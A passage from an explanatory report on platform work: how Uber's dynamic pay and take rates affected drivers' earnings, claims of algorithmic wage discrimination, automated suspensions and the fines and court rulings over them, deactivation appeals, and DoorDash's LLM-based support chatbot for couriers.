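| Share of logged-in time spent on jobs | 60% | 53% | −7 points |

Pay for time spent on jobs hardly fell. Roughly four-fifths of the drop in hourly earnings came from longer waits between jobs. Binns and colleagues report that standby time had grown by more than an hour a week since 2022, and that in most months since 2023 drivers spent longer waiting for work than carrying passengers. Drivers at the workshop blamed the number of new recruits. If they were right, much of the loss came from the size of the workforce, not the new pay formula, although the company influences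 both.

Changes in pay varied between drivers. Of the 114 drivers with data for every month of the two years, 93 earned less per hour after the change. The group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The 21 who did better had earned about as much as the others before the change and earned more afterwards, although the gap narrowed towards the end of 2024. The researchers found no clear difference between the two sets of drivers in hours or experience, but the 21 had slightly higher acceptance rates, and more of their trips paid them about 76 per cent of the fare.

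The widening gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because if drivers are sorted by whether their pay rose or fell, the two groups' pay will diverge even if the changes were pure chance. The count of 93 out of 114 does not have this problem.

A similar split appeared at the grocery-delivery company Shipt. In an earlier study, Dana Calacci and Alex Pentland worked with workers' groups to build a tool that collected pay data from screenshots. Binns and colleagues summarise the result as showing that Shipt's new pay algorithm affected workers' pay inconsistently. An average for the whole workforce would have hidden this from the workers whose pay fell.

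The Oxford team measured how predictable pay was by training simple statistical models on one year's trips and using them to predict pay in another year, based on more than 60 details such as distance, duration and time of day. They scored the models with R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023, the year dynamic pricing began. The team concludes that what drivers had learned over the years about which trips pay well may no longer have helped them.

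That conclusion is probably too strong. A model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 for 2024. If dynamic pricing had made all earlier experience useless, those models should have failed too. The 2022 model's score of −54 suggests that it was unstable and made some wildly wrong predictions. A model trained on 2023 data also scored 0.89 for 2024, so pay under the new system follows patterns that a model can detect using data from everyone's trips, though a single driver has far less data.

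Binns and colleagues acknowledge two broader limits of the audit. The drivers were volunteers, 258 out of about 100,000 in the country, and people who sign up with a campaigning organisation may be more likely to have had trouble with Uber. The study also compares the years before and after a change without a group of drivers who stayed on the old system. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed over the same period, so the study cannot establish how much of the fall in earnings was due to dynamic pricing.

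### How a steady average can hide a larger share

When the BBC reported in 2025 that Uber took up to 47 per cent of a fare, Uber replied that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its take rate had been stable for years. The Oxford data partly support the company. The average take rate across trips stayed at 25 per cent, but the median rose to 29 per cent, and only 46 per cent of drivers still kept at least three-quarters of the fare on average.

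Over the same period, the amount left for Uber after paying the driver rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour on a trip. Three imaginary trips show how this finding and the previous one can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other.

| Fare | Take rate | Platform keeps | Driver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | 0% | £0 | £8 |
| £12 | 25% | £3 | £9 |
| £40 | 50% | £20 | £20 |
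| **£60 in total** | **25% on average** | **£23** | **£37** |

The three take rates average 25 per cent, but the platform keeps £23 of the £60, or 38 per cent. A fixed commission of 25 per cent would have given it £15. The average rate is lower because it counts each trip equally, whereas the platform's revenue depends mostly on the expensive trips. Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the real data, where Uber's share was larger the more passengers paid per minute. On the trips where Uber took the largest share, drivers earned less per minute in pounds, not only as a share of the fare.

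The 38 per cent rise probably had other causes too. Its starting period includes 2020, when Uber's commission in these data was still 20 per cent. The researchers also do not say that they adjusted the two amounts for inflation, which was high in those years.

Since around the start of 2025, Uber has shown British drivers a weekly average of its take rate. Whether this average would reveal the pattern depends on how Uber calculates it. In the example, dividing the week's total take by its total fares gives 38 per cent, while averaging the three rates gives 25 per cent. Uber also subtracts passengers' discounts and fees owed to third parties from its share, but the Oxford team did not. The company and its critics can therefore quote different take rates for the same week without either inventing figures.

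### Take rates in the United States

American drivers mostly lack the right to demand their data, so researchers have collected it in other ways. For *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) built a website with a drivers' union in Colorado. Drivers connect their Uber accounts through a payroll-data service, which retrieves the passenger's price and the driver's pay for their past trips. The researchers checked the service by booking rides with a member of the team who drives for Uber.

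For 45 drivers and 76,625 trips between 2017 and 2024, the take rate averaged 30 per cent. It peaked at about 44 per cent around 2021 and 2022, fell to about 24 per cent in 2024 and then began to rise again. The researchers believe dynamic pay reached many American cities in early 2022, so the fall seems to count against the view that it simply lets the company take more. But they could not establish when dynamic pay reached Colorado, so the timing is inconclusive.

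The company took a larger share on some of the trips drivers value highly. The most common take rate was 39 per cent during surges and 27 per cent at other times, though the average for surge trips was only 31 per cent. Airport trips showed a much smaller difference.

Before seeing their results, drivers guessed that Uber took 55 per cent of their fares. The true figure for those who answered was 33 per cent, still more than the 21 per cent they thought would be fair. People may imagine a worse number when they cannot see the real one, which is a practical reason for a company to publish it.

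Calacci and colleagues dropped every trip with a negative take rate, which pushes the average up. They also counted only the company's fee, leaving out tolls, taxes and similar charges, so their take rate can be lower than one calculated as 1 − w/p. It is therefore not directly comparable with the British figures.

The union wanted the data for a campaign, and its organisers believe the data helped them negotiate a Colorado law. Since February 2025, the law has required companies to show drivers, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. In public, the organisers found individual trips on which Uber had kept 80 per cent or more of the fare more useful than the averages.

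### Why drivers do not simply leave

In a fully competitive labour market, a platform that paid too little would lose its drivers to rivals. Monopsony is an employer's power to pay less than the competitive wage without losing most of its workers. Economists measure it by how strongly the supply of labour responds to pay.

Fisher estimates that a 1 per cent cut in Uber's hourly earnings in the United States would reduce the hours that drivers supply by 4.27 per cent. That is a strong response, but under perfect competition drivers would leave en masse. In the textbook model, an employer pays workers a fraction $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of what their work is worth to it, where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage fall in hours after a 1 per cent pay cut. Here that fraction is 4.27/5.27, or 81 per cent. Ride-hailing is more complicated because fares and waiting times also change. After allowing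 for this, Fisher concludes that Uber's power lowers drivers' earnings by about 15 per cent, and that passengers do not get lower fares in return.

Fisher's preferred remedy is a cap on Uber's commission. Lowering the commission by 15 percentage points would raise hourly earnings by 14 per cent, even after Uber raised its prices in response. A minimum wage that covers only time spent carrying passengers would probably backfire, because Uber would raise fares, fewer people would book, and drivers would wait longer without pay. The estimates use figures from around 2017, when Uber still paid by time and distance, so they reflect Uber's power before dynamic pay gave the company a new way to use it.

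*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) examines what happened when Lyft introduced an earnings guarantee and gave drivers more information. Drivers worked longer hours, spent more of those hours on trips, and earned more per trip and per hour. They also became more likely to accept the most profitable trips. Because Lyft introduced both changes at once, it is hard to know which of them mattered. The paper suggests that a platform's own guarantee could replace a legal minimum wage, but the company can withdraw such a guarantee at any time.

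Employers can also have market power on platforms where clients choose the price. *Examining the market power of on-demand labor platforms in the gig economy* (Works, 2018), a summary for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes research on online labour markets that traces this power to the number of employers on a platform, the shortage of well-paid jobs, and workers' own preferences.

Caldwell and Oehlsen (2018), in *Monopsony and the Gender Wage Gap*, explain that an employer with this kind of power gains by offering less to workers who are less able or willing to leave. To measure how readily men and women moved their work elsewhere, they worked with a national ride-hailing company that offered random samples of drivers pay rises of different sizes. In principle, a company could use the same kind of data to estimate how willing an individual worker is to leave.

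### Do platforms pay people differently for the same job?

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the law professor Veena Dubal draws on several years of research among ride-hailing drivers to argue that platforms already use detailed data to produce hourly pay that is unpredictable, variable and personal. She calls this algorithmic wage discrimination. The idea comes from price discrimination, in which a shop charges each customer the most they will pay, except that the platform would pay each worker the least they will accept.

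Suppose three drivers could each do a £16 trip. Ana would accept £8, Ben £9 and Carl £14. If the platform must offer everyone the same, it does best by offering £9. Ana and Ben accept, Carl refuses, and the platform keeps £14 from two trips. If it can pay each driver separately, it offers £8, £9 and £14. It now keeps £17 from three trips, Carl has work and another passenger gets a ride. But Ana earns £1 less than before, and £6 less than Carl for the same job, because she would accept less.

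Ordinary pay records cannot easily show whether an app discriminates between workers. Two drivers may earn different amounts because one works on Friday nights, knows the city better or turns down bad offers. Dynamic pay also varies by job, and no two trips are quite alike. *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (2024) reports that its researchers lacked the data to separate discrimination from other explanations.

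Drivers have tried to get around this by comparing phones. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) describes two brothers who opened the Uber app in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, with slightly better pay for one brother. *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* (San Francisco Public Press) reports that other drivers have laid their phones on one table and seen different amounts for the same ride, on both Uber and Lyft.

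These comparisons are good evidence that two people can get different offers for the same work, but they do not show why. A company that tests prices at random would produce the same result, and Calacci and colleagues cite a page on which Uber acknowledges that it may test prices in ways it does not describe. It may make little difference to Ana whether a formula or a random test cost her £6, but it matters for Dubal's accusation that the platform uses what it knows about workers to set their pay.

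Convincing proof would need records of every offer, including those that drivers refused, with the time, place and amount. Researchers could then check whether drivers in the same spot got different offers for the same job, whether the same people kept getting the lower ones, and whether a driver's offers fell after a run of accepting low pay. Better still, they could run an experiment, randomly assigning matched drivers to accept nearly everything or to be selective for some weeks, and then comparing their offers for identical trips. The platform could also settle the question by letting an independent examiner see which inputs its pay software uses.

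Uber denies that it tailors pay to individual drivers. In February 2024, however, its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the company's focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and behaviour. This could mean that Uber pays drivers different amounts for the same trip, as critics claim, or only that it chooses which trips to offer each driver. Sending airport trips to drivers who like them, for example, could affect earnings even if the pay for a given trip were the same for every driver.

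*Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026), a preliminary study of American Uber drivers, is the most ambitious test of the charge so far. Kala compares places that moved to algorithmic pay in 2022 with places that moved at other times or kept the old rates, which the Oxford team could not do. After the change, average earnings per trip fell and differences between drivers grew, while passengers' fares and drivers' waits between trips also fell. Drivers who rejected fewer offers lost more. This matches the example of Ana and Carl, and Kala interprets it as a sign that Uber's software learns how little each driver will accept.

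The link between rejections and earnings could have another explanation. The same change let drivers see the payment before accepting a trip, so selective drivers could skip badly paid trips, while drivers who accepted everything still took them. Selective drivers would then lose less even if Uber made identical offers to everybody. The study makes individualised pay more plausible but does not prove it.

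Workers elsewhere suspect that platforms favour newcomers. In India, a person interviewed for *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) reported frequent complaints that new recruits get more orders and better pay than experienced workers. The Oxford data hint at the same thing, since drivers who joined Uber after dynamic pricing began earned more per hour than those who had been there throughout. A platform might well pay extra to keep people in their first months. The gap might also arise because new drivers choose better hours or work more where fares are high.

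In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court for drivers in seven European countries, including the UK, France and Germany. *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm* (Booth, 2026) reports the claim that Uber's pay system broke privacy law and pushed down earnings. According to *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300* (Richardson, 2026), the claim puts the average loss for affected British drivers at £5,300 a year since 2021. The fall of £3.14 an hour in the Oxford audit would add up to that sum over about 1,700 hours logged in, roughly a year of full-time work. The claimants will have to show that dynamic pay caused the fall, which the audit could not do.

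## What happens when the system suspends or dismisses a worker?

When a platform closes a worker's account, income from that platform stops at once. In November 2020 the Texan delivery company Favor closed the account of Lucy M., alleging that she had not completed a delivery. She sent pictures and location data to its support team showing that she had, and Favor reinstated her a week later. She told Human Rights Watch that by then she had fallen behind on her rent, because Favor was her only source of income.

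### What triggers a deactivation

Human Rights Watch compared the written policies of six American platforms. Workers can lose their accounts for theft, harassment, discrimination or violence, but also for late deliveries, frequent cancellations, low ratings or a badly maintained vehicle. A platform may suspend workers for poor performance until they take a course or correct the problem, and permanently close their accounts if they do not.

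A customer's complaint is often one person's word against another's. Platforms have good reason to act on some complaints before checking them, because drivers are alone with passengers and a report of assault may be true. But complaints can be vague or prejudiced. *Striking Back*, by Capital & Main, describes a Chicago driver named Moses, whom Uber locked out after a customer said they "felt uncomfortable" with him. He suspected racial bias and could not reach anyone who knew more. He then drove only for Lyft and earned little more than half his former income.

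Fraud checks look for suspicious patterns in a worker's trips. In Europe, Uber suspended drivers when its software flagged them for apparently taking needless detours to raise the fare, or accepting trips they did not mean to complete, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), a Reuters report. In court proceedings in Amsterdam, Uber described another automated check, which compared a driver's completed rides with the cancelled rides for which the driver had collected a fee. It flagged drivers who collected too many of these fees in a short time. Some drivers might do this on purpose, but an honest driver could also be flagged after waiting outside a stadium for passengers who never appear.

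In account renting, someone with an approved account lets another person work under their name, so customers do not know who is coming to the door. Enriquez and Anttila (2025), in *Lessons from Regulating Automated Management*, count this among the harms of platform work because it can force migrants into undocumented arrangements with whoever controls the account. To prevent it, apps ask workers for a selfie from time to time, and software compares it with the photograph on file. Platforms also check licences, insurance and vehicle inspections, and may block a worker whose paperwork is late even when nobody suspects wrongdoing.

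### Which decisions people take

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for suspending and deactivating drivers automatically and for telling them too little about it. European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone when they seriously affect someone. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority says Uber has since stopped the practice. Uber has appealed.

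CNIL, the French authority, worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart and explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) which steps involved no human. Uber disputes part of this account.

| Ground | Temporary suspension | Permanent closure |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | Automatic, according to the regulators. Uber says these suspensions were usually brief. | Uber says that staff reviewed every case. |
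| Low ratings | Automatic, according to the regulators. | Sometimes automatic, according to the regulators. Uber says it never automated these decisions. |

Uber also argues that the fine is out of proportion, because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have been more common. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority has not published its own count of the drivers affected.

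The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already considered how much staff must do before a decision counts as human, in an April 2023 ruling on claims by drivers whom Uber had permanently removed for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, Uber notified the drivers that they had broken its terms but had no personal contact with them. Uber argued that software only flagged possible fraud and that two members of its risk team then made the decision, according to *Uber judgment* by the law firm BDK Advokati. A lower court had accepted this argument.

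The appeal court found that Uber had not shown the review by its team in Kraków to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), a set of barristers in London. The court therefore treated the deactivations as fully automated, which gave the drivers a right to an explanation. The ruling goes further than the regulators' later finding on fraud, which covered only temporary suspensions. This may be partly because the court required Uber to show what its staff had done.

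The court also rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an Amsterdam court found in October 2023 that Uber had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. The October ruling concerned two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom.

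A related ruling in April 2023 went against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Europe. Ola's drivers had asked to see, among other things, a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", according to WageIndicator. Drivers cannot contest such a score unless they know it exists.

### How an accurate test can accuse many innocent people

The value of human review depends partly on what share of the workers flagged by software are innocent. Most of them can be innocent even when the software rarely flags honest workers.

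A hypothetical platform has 100,000 honest workers and 1,000 cheats. Its fraud test flags 90 per cent of the cheats and 1 per cent of the honest workers.

| Hypothetical platform | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest workers | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Cheats | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **All workers** | **1,900** | **99,100** | **101,000** |

Of the 1,900 people flagged, 1,000 (53 per cent) are innocent. The platform could still truthfully say that its test gives the right answer for 98.9 per cent of workers. There are so many honest workers that a small error rate among them produces more accusations than a high detection rate among the cheats.

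In general, if there are $H$ honest workers and $C$ cheats, the test wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the honest workers, and it catches a fraction $d$ of the cheats, then

$$\text{innocent share of those flagged} = \frac{fH}{fH + dC}$$

If the platform had 10,000 cheats instead of 1,000, the same test would flag 9,000 of them, and only 10 per cent of the accused would be innocent. A worker or a judge therefore needs to know how common cheating is, as well as the test's error rate, to decide how far to trust an accusation.

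Careful reviewers can correct much of this. Suppose they clear 90 per cent of the innocent workers flagged and mistakenly clear 10 per cent of the cheats. The platform then deactivates 100 innocent people and 810 cheats, so 11 per cent of those it removes are innocent. If the reviewers instead deactivate everyone the software flags, 53 per cent are innocent. This is why the conduct of Uber's reviewers mattered in Amsterdam.

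A platform can also require stronger evidence before it flags a worker. If it flagged only 0.1 per cent of honest workers but caught 60 per cent of cheats, it would flag fewer innocent people, 100 in all, but 400 cheats would escape instead of 100. Missed fraud mainly hurts the company and its customers, while a false alarm mainly hurts the worker, so unless the company also loses something when it wrongly deactivates someone, it has a reason to accept more false alarms than its workers would.

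Platforms repeat some checks, which raises the risk that an honest worker will eventually fail one. If a selfie check wrongly failed 1 per cent of honest workers each week, and the errors were random, about 41 per cent of them would fail at least once in a year. The errors probably cluster, because software may find some faces harder to match than others. Fewer workers would then fail, but those who did would fail repeatedly. A string of failures may therefore be weaker evidence that someone else is using the account than it seems, because the later failures may have the same cause as the first.

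In 2021 Uber removed Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black Uber Eats courier in England, from its platform after identity checks, citing "continued mismatches" between his selfies and his profile photograph. He brought a race discrimination claim to an employment tribunal, with support from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. Uber restored his access and settled the claim in 2024, so the tribunal never decided whether the software had discriminated. Uber said that its checks include "robust human review" and that automated face verification was not the reason he had temporarily lost access.

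No one outside the platforms has the data to calculate real false-alarm rates for fraud or identity checks. A 2023 Human Rights Watch survey of 127 platform workers in Texas gives a rough indication for deactivations generally. Forty had lost access at least once, and nearly half of those said the company had eventually cleared them. Some of the others may also have been innocent but unable to prove it. The share cleared is close to the 53 per cent in the example only by coincidence.

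### The notice and the first appeal

Uber told officials in Minnesota that, "whenever possible", it warns users when their accounts are at risk and gives a reason for deactivation. Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023) sets out the policy. The qualification is understandable, because details of a complaint might identify the passenger and details of a fraud rule might help people evade it. But a worker who is told only that their account has broken the terms of use cannot know what evidence to send.

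A third of the deactivated workers in the Texas survey received no explanation, and a majority said the explanation was unclear or not very clear. More than a third could not work out how to appeal. Workers generally had to appeal through the app or by email, often to call-centre staff with little power to reverse the decision.

Some workers accept a penalty they think is wrong, because contesting it would take more effort. In November 2020 Shipt told Sandra C., a worker in Austin, that more than 10 per cent of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Her screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month. She took the course anyway. Five days later, Shipt deactivated her for not taking it. She had to complete it twice more before the company let her back, and she estimated that she lost hundreds of dollars that week.

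Italy's data protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian delivery company, for how it managed riders. In 2021 it imposed a fine of €2.6 million and ordered the company to let riders contest automated decisions and get a person to intervene. The authority opened a second investigation after a rider died in a road accident in Florence in 2022. After his death, Foodinho had sent him a standard message telling him it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. In 2024 the authority fined the company €5 million, ordered it to rewrite its deactivation messages, and banned it from further processing riders' facial-recognition data.

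California's Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, keeps app-based drivers self-employed but requires companies to let them appeal against deactivation. Rideshare Drivers United, which represents about 20,000 app-based workers, sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that it ignores this requirement (Wallace, 2026, *Rideshare drivers sue Uber for deactivations without appeal*). Uber told Capital & Main that it has a "human-led" appeals process.

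### Appeals with a representative

Washington State gives ride-hailing drivers much more help. A Seattle ordinance that took effect in July 2021 was the first in the United States to let drivers challenge deactivations before an outside body. A state law replaced it for deactivations from January 2023 onward. *FareShare* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes the process, based on six months of work with the drivers' union that handles the appeals.

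The company must tell a deactivated driver how to contact the union. A union representative, often one who speaks the driver's first language, interviews the driver for up to an hour and collects messages, emails and earnings records. The union's lawyers then ask the company for its reasons and try to negotiate. If that fails, the case can go to a panel that includes a neutral member both sides have accepted. The panel decides whether the company had just cause, and it can order the company to reactivate the driver and pay for lost earnings. Most cases settle before they reach the panel.

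Lost pay depends on what the driver earned in the 12 weeks before deactivation. If $E$ is the total for those 84 days and $n$ is the number of days without access, then

$$\text{lost pay} = \frac{E}{84} \times n$$

with interest at 12 per cent on top. A driver who had earned $12,600 would have an average of $150 a day, so 40 days without access would give a claim of $6,000 before interest. If the company neither supplies earnings records nor accepts the driver's own, the claim uses a fixed $200 a day.

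Some deactivated drivers also lose access to evidence they need, because they can no longer open the app to see what they earned. Representatives used to photograph 12 weeks of statements on drivers' phones and type the figures into a spreadsheet, and sometimes had to call drivers back for missing weeks. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built a tool that retrieves the records automatically, which could cut the time to prepare a report from two or three hours to two minutes. Security warnings from the platforms frightened some drivers when they connected their accounts to the tool.

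Between July 2021 and December 2023, 80 per cent of the drivers who qualified for representation got their deactivations overturned. The union says that more than 1,400 drivers have been reactivated since the protections began, and that payments have totalled about $3.5 million. That averages about $2,500 per reactivated driver.

The 80 per cent figure does not mean that platforms are wrong in four out of five deactivations. Drivers with a weak case are less likely to appeal, and many cases do not qualify. Drivers can appeal only if they lose access for at least three days in a row, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process* reports that Uber's agreement with the state also excludes deactivations for assault, harassment,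 discrimination, fraud, and driving under the influence. The scheme therefore does not cover fraud accusations like those in the Amsterdam cases. Companies may also reinstate some drivers because arbitration would cost more.

Even so, a company that had already investigated its cases carefully should not lose or concede so many of them. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) evaluated Seattle's original scheme using a survey of 134 drivers, focus groups with 16, and case records. It points to growing evidence that companies do not follow their own policies on warnings and due process. The study also found patterns of racial bias in who lost their accounts, according to *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023). The bias could come from passengers' complaints, the way companies handle them, or both.

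### How common deactivation is

No independent survey gives a reliable rate of deactivation for drivers in general. The Texas survey's 40 out of 127 is 31 per cent, but Human Rights Watch warns that its sample does not represent other workers. In California, Rideshare Drivers United and the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights group, surveyed more than 800 drivers in 2022. The Caucus reports that two-thirds had been deactivated, while Rideshare Drivers United's *Fired By App* (2023) gives 40 per cent. The two organisations may have counted temporary suspensions differently. Both campaign against unfair deactivation, and drivers who have lost an account are more likely to answer such a survey.

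Figures on appeals in New York differ even more. The Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund surveyed drivers there and found that 95 per cent of the 154 who had appealed against deactivation by Uber remained locked out. The Independent Drivers Guild, which runs an appeals process for the city's drivers, says it got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in one year, 90 per cent of the cases it opened. The Guild's president suggested that the survey's organisers had been the victims of fraud, according to Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*.

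Both sets of figures could be roughly right. A survey about deactivation will more easily attract drivers who are still locked out than those who have gone back to work. The Guild's cases, by contrast, include some that are easy to resolve. It told Work-Bites, for *NYC App-Based Drivers*, that drivers often face "permanent" deactivation over fixable problems such as late vehicle inspections. Uber could not confirm the 4,000 figure and said it might include people it had deactivated more than a year earlier.

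Better data may come from Seattle. Since January 2025, a separate ordinance has required delivery and other app companies there to publish their deactivation policies, give most workers notice and the records behind a decision, and let them challenge it. Companies must also send the city data on deactivations and the outcomes of challenges, in a format the Seattle Office of Labor Standards (2025) has specified. Uber and Instacart sued to stop the law, but a federal appeals court refused to block it in March 2026, as the City of Seattle's *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* reports. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* says that the city can enforce only some of the law's procedural requirements, such as notice, until the end of May 2027.

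## What is it like when the app is the main contact with the firm?

Platform workers' contact with the firm is usually much more routine than a deactivation, and often very limited. *The Automation of Management and the Multiplication of Labor* opens with its author's first day as a bicycle courier for a food-delivery platform in Berlin, in February 2019. In a small office, an employee had the new riders download the app and showed them a short slide presentation. Nobody asked about their experience or why they wanted the job. When they asked how to get shifts and make deliveries, the employee told them, "Just follow the app and you'll be fine." They left with the app and a scarf a little over an hour after arriving.

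The author rode for the company for six months. After that first meeting, the author's only personal contact with staff was two phone calls and a few chats in the app, and at least some of the chat replies were automated. One rider's experience shows that a company can run the job this way, but it doesn't show how riders usually feel about it.

Some of the people interviewed for the same research had good reasons to like the arrangement. Bastián, a Chilean rider on a one-year visa, said he could work for Deliveroo with few papers and no German. Cristina, who had recently arrived from Buenos Aires and cleaned homes through the platform Helpling, said it was easier to get a job without an interview in German or English. Part of the appeal for both was having no manager to interview them. The article is more critical, arguing that automated management makes it cheap to hire people for a few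 weeks and then let them go, and that platforms profit from migrants who have few other options.

### Who workers think is in charge

*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* reports that many workers in India do not believe that software manages them. For the study, two researchers connected with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras interviewed 16 people who drove, made deliveries or did jobs in customers' homes. They held most of the interviews in person, in and around Delhi and in Bengaluru. They also spoke to 21 platform executives, business leaders and advocates for workers. One of the researchers had worked for an Indian platform.

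When the researchers asked who decided on orders, pay and incentives, workers named a supervisor, a team leader, a store manager, a central team, or "a team in Bangalore". Many thought people made the decisions and the app carried them out. Most were unfamiliar with AI. One had heard of it but said his company did not use it. Another thought companies should start using it to allocate orders, because he often got orders in the opposite direction to where he was heading.

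The study treats the workers' belief as a sign of how opaque the system is. But the workers are partly right, because people at the company do set the rules, though they are probably wrong about individual orders, which no team leader hands out one by one. A courier who thinks a manager is withholding orders may suspect a grudge and look for someone to persuade, when the cause is a rule that applies to everyone.

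The workers did not think the app handled pay or jobs fairly. Drivers complained that it made no allowance for traffic when they were late to a pick-up. One worker sent the required selfie in his company T-shirt and got a penalty for not wearing it. Another said a friend sometimes worked on his account without the selfie check detecting it. A driver on a platform that supplies drivers for hire said the platform deactivates drivers when a customer complains about an accident, even if someone else caused the accident.

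Others had clearly gained. One unemployed electrician had tried without success to find customers by approaching people and handing out his card. He now supports his family and pays off his debt through platform work. For many of the 16, though, platform work was one of few options and not their first choice.

More information might not help every worker. One said that people like him would not understand the "maths" even if companies explained it, and another had never opened the part of the app that reported his acceptance rate and punctuality. Explanations can still be useful, but a driver stuck in traffic mostly needs to know whether the delay will count against him and whom he can tell, which a page of statistics may not show.

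### Guessing the rules

Workers who do not know the rules come up with theories about them. Riders for Wolt, a delivery company founded in Finland, gave several to the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. In the group's *Wolt*, one rider suggests that some colleagues get fewer orders because they are lazy and ride slowly, which contradicts the company's transparency report. Another was convinced that late deliveries and customers' ratings affected his orders. Wolt states in its report that customers rate the delivery as a whole and not the rider, but this did not reassure him, because riders see neither the ratings nor the consequences of being late. A Wolt manager replied that more than half of its couriers feel well informed about its algorithms, which could still leave a large minority who do not.

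Some workers test their theories about the app. Lindsey Cameron, a professor at the Wharton business school who studies ride-hailing drivers, told the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that drivers turn the app off and on, or decline several rides in a row to try to push up surge pay. But a driver who refuses three rides and then sees a better fare cannot know whether that fare would have come anyway.

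Drivers have swapped such findings in online forums since the early days of Uber and Lyft, when Lee and colleagues used the forums as a source. A forum can collect far more cases than one driver can, but the cases people post may be misleading. Suppose 1,000 drivers try refusing three rides, and 200 of them get a better offer soon afterwards by chance. If most of the 200 post about it and most of the other 800 do not, readers will see more than 100 reports that the trick works. Forums should be more reliable about facts that members can check, such as a new pay rate.

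One theory in India is that platforms slow down a courier's orders just before the courier reaches a bonus target, which would save the company the bonus. But couriers may also tend to approach their targets late in a shift, when fewer customers are ordering, and near misses are easy to remember. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations through interviews, but they could use dispatch records to compare the waits of couriers just short of a target with those of couriers in the same place at the same time who had already passed theirs.

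### Asking for help

Every worker in the Indian study brought up chat support, the app feature they used most. One said that during deliveries, "it's only the chat support that is there to help us." It worked well for urgent and common problems, such as cancelling an order or contacting a customer, but badly for disputes over pay, penalties and deactivated accounts. In those disputes, workers complained that answers were inadequate, reasons were missing and decisions had no deadline. Some platforms let workers call the support team, but others made them file a request and wait for a call. One worker said a platform's chatbot "does not listen to or understand our issues".

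One interviewee described a food courier who lost ₹3,200, possibly a large part of a week's income, after one customer complaint. Before the pandemic, workers with such a problem could go to a local company representative, and staff often visited workers. Platforms have since cut these jobs sharply and rely more on chatbots. Workers in Colombia also deal with platforms mostly through AI chats and call centres, according to *‘My boss, the app’* (Sanchez Vargas and Maldonado Castañeda, 2022).

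Older support systems were poor partly because they followed a script. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* that DoorDash's previous system could quickly resolve only a small subset of its couriers' problems. Couriers also struggled to find the right help article, and all the articles were in English.

DoorDash's newer chatbot uses a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. It summarises the courier's problem, looks for similar past cases and the help articles that resolved them, and writes an answer from those articles. Early answers sometimes sounded right but were wrong, often because the model had learned outdated or incorrect information about DoorDash from public websites. The company added a check that compares each answer with the articles and blocks those that fail. DoorDash reports that the check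 reduced invented answers by 90 per cent. Its engineers also say such a chatbot is hard to test, because its answers vary and a change that helps with one kind of problem may make it worse at another.

A chatbot that relies on articles cannot answer a question that none of them covers. *A scalable LLM approach to enhancing chatbot knowledge with user-generated content* (Luo, Jia and Xie, 2025) describes how DoorDash fills these gaps. Software groups the chats that the bot passed to support staff, a language model drafts new articles from their solutions, and staff check the drafts. For some of the busiest topics, the share of chats passed to a person fell from 78 to 43 per cent in a controlled test.

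That is a large improvement, but the test covered customers as well as couriers, and someone who gives up on the chatbot does not reach a person either. The new articles also deal only with requests for information. A courier can learn from them how ratings work, but cannot use them to establish that the restaurant caused a late delivery. Disputes of this second kind upset the Indian workers most, and Jia and colleagues accept that complex cases still need people.

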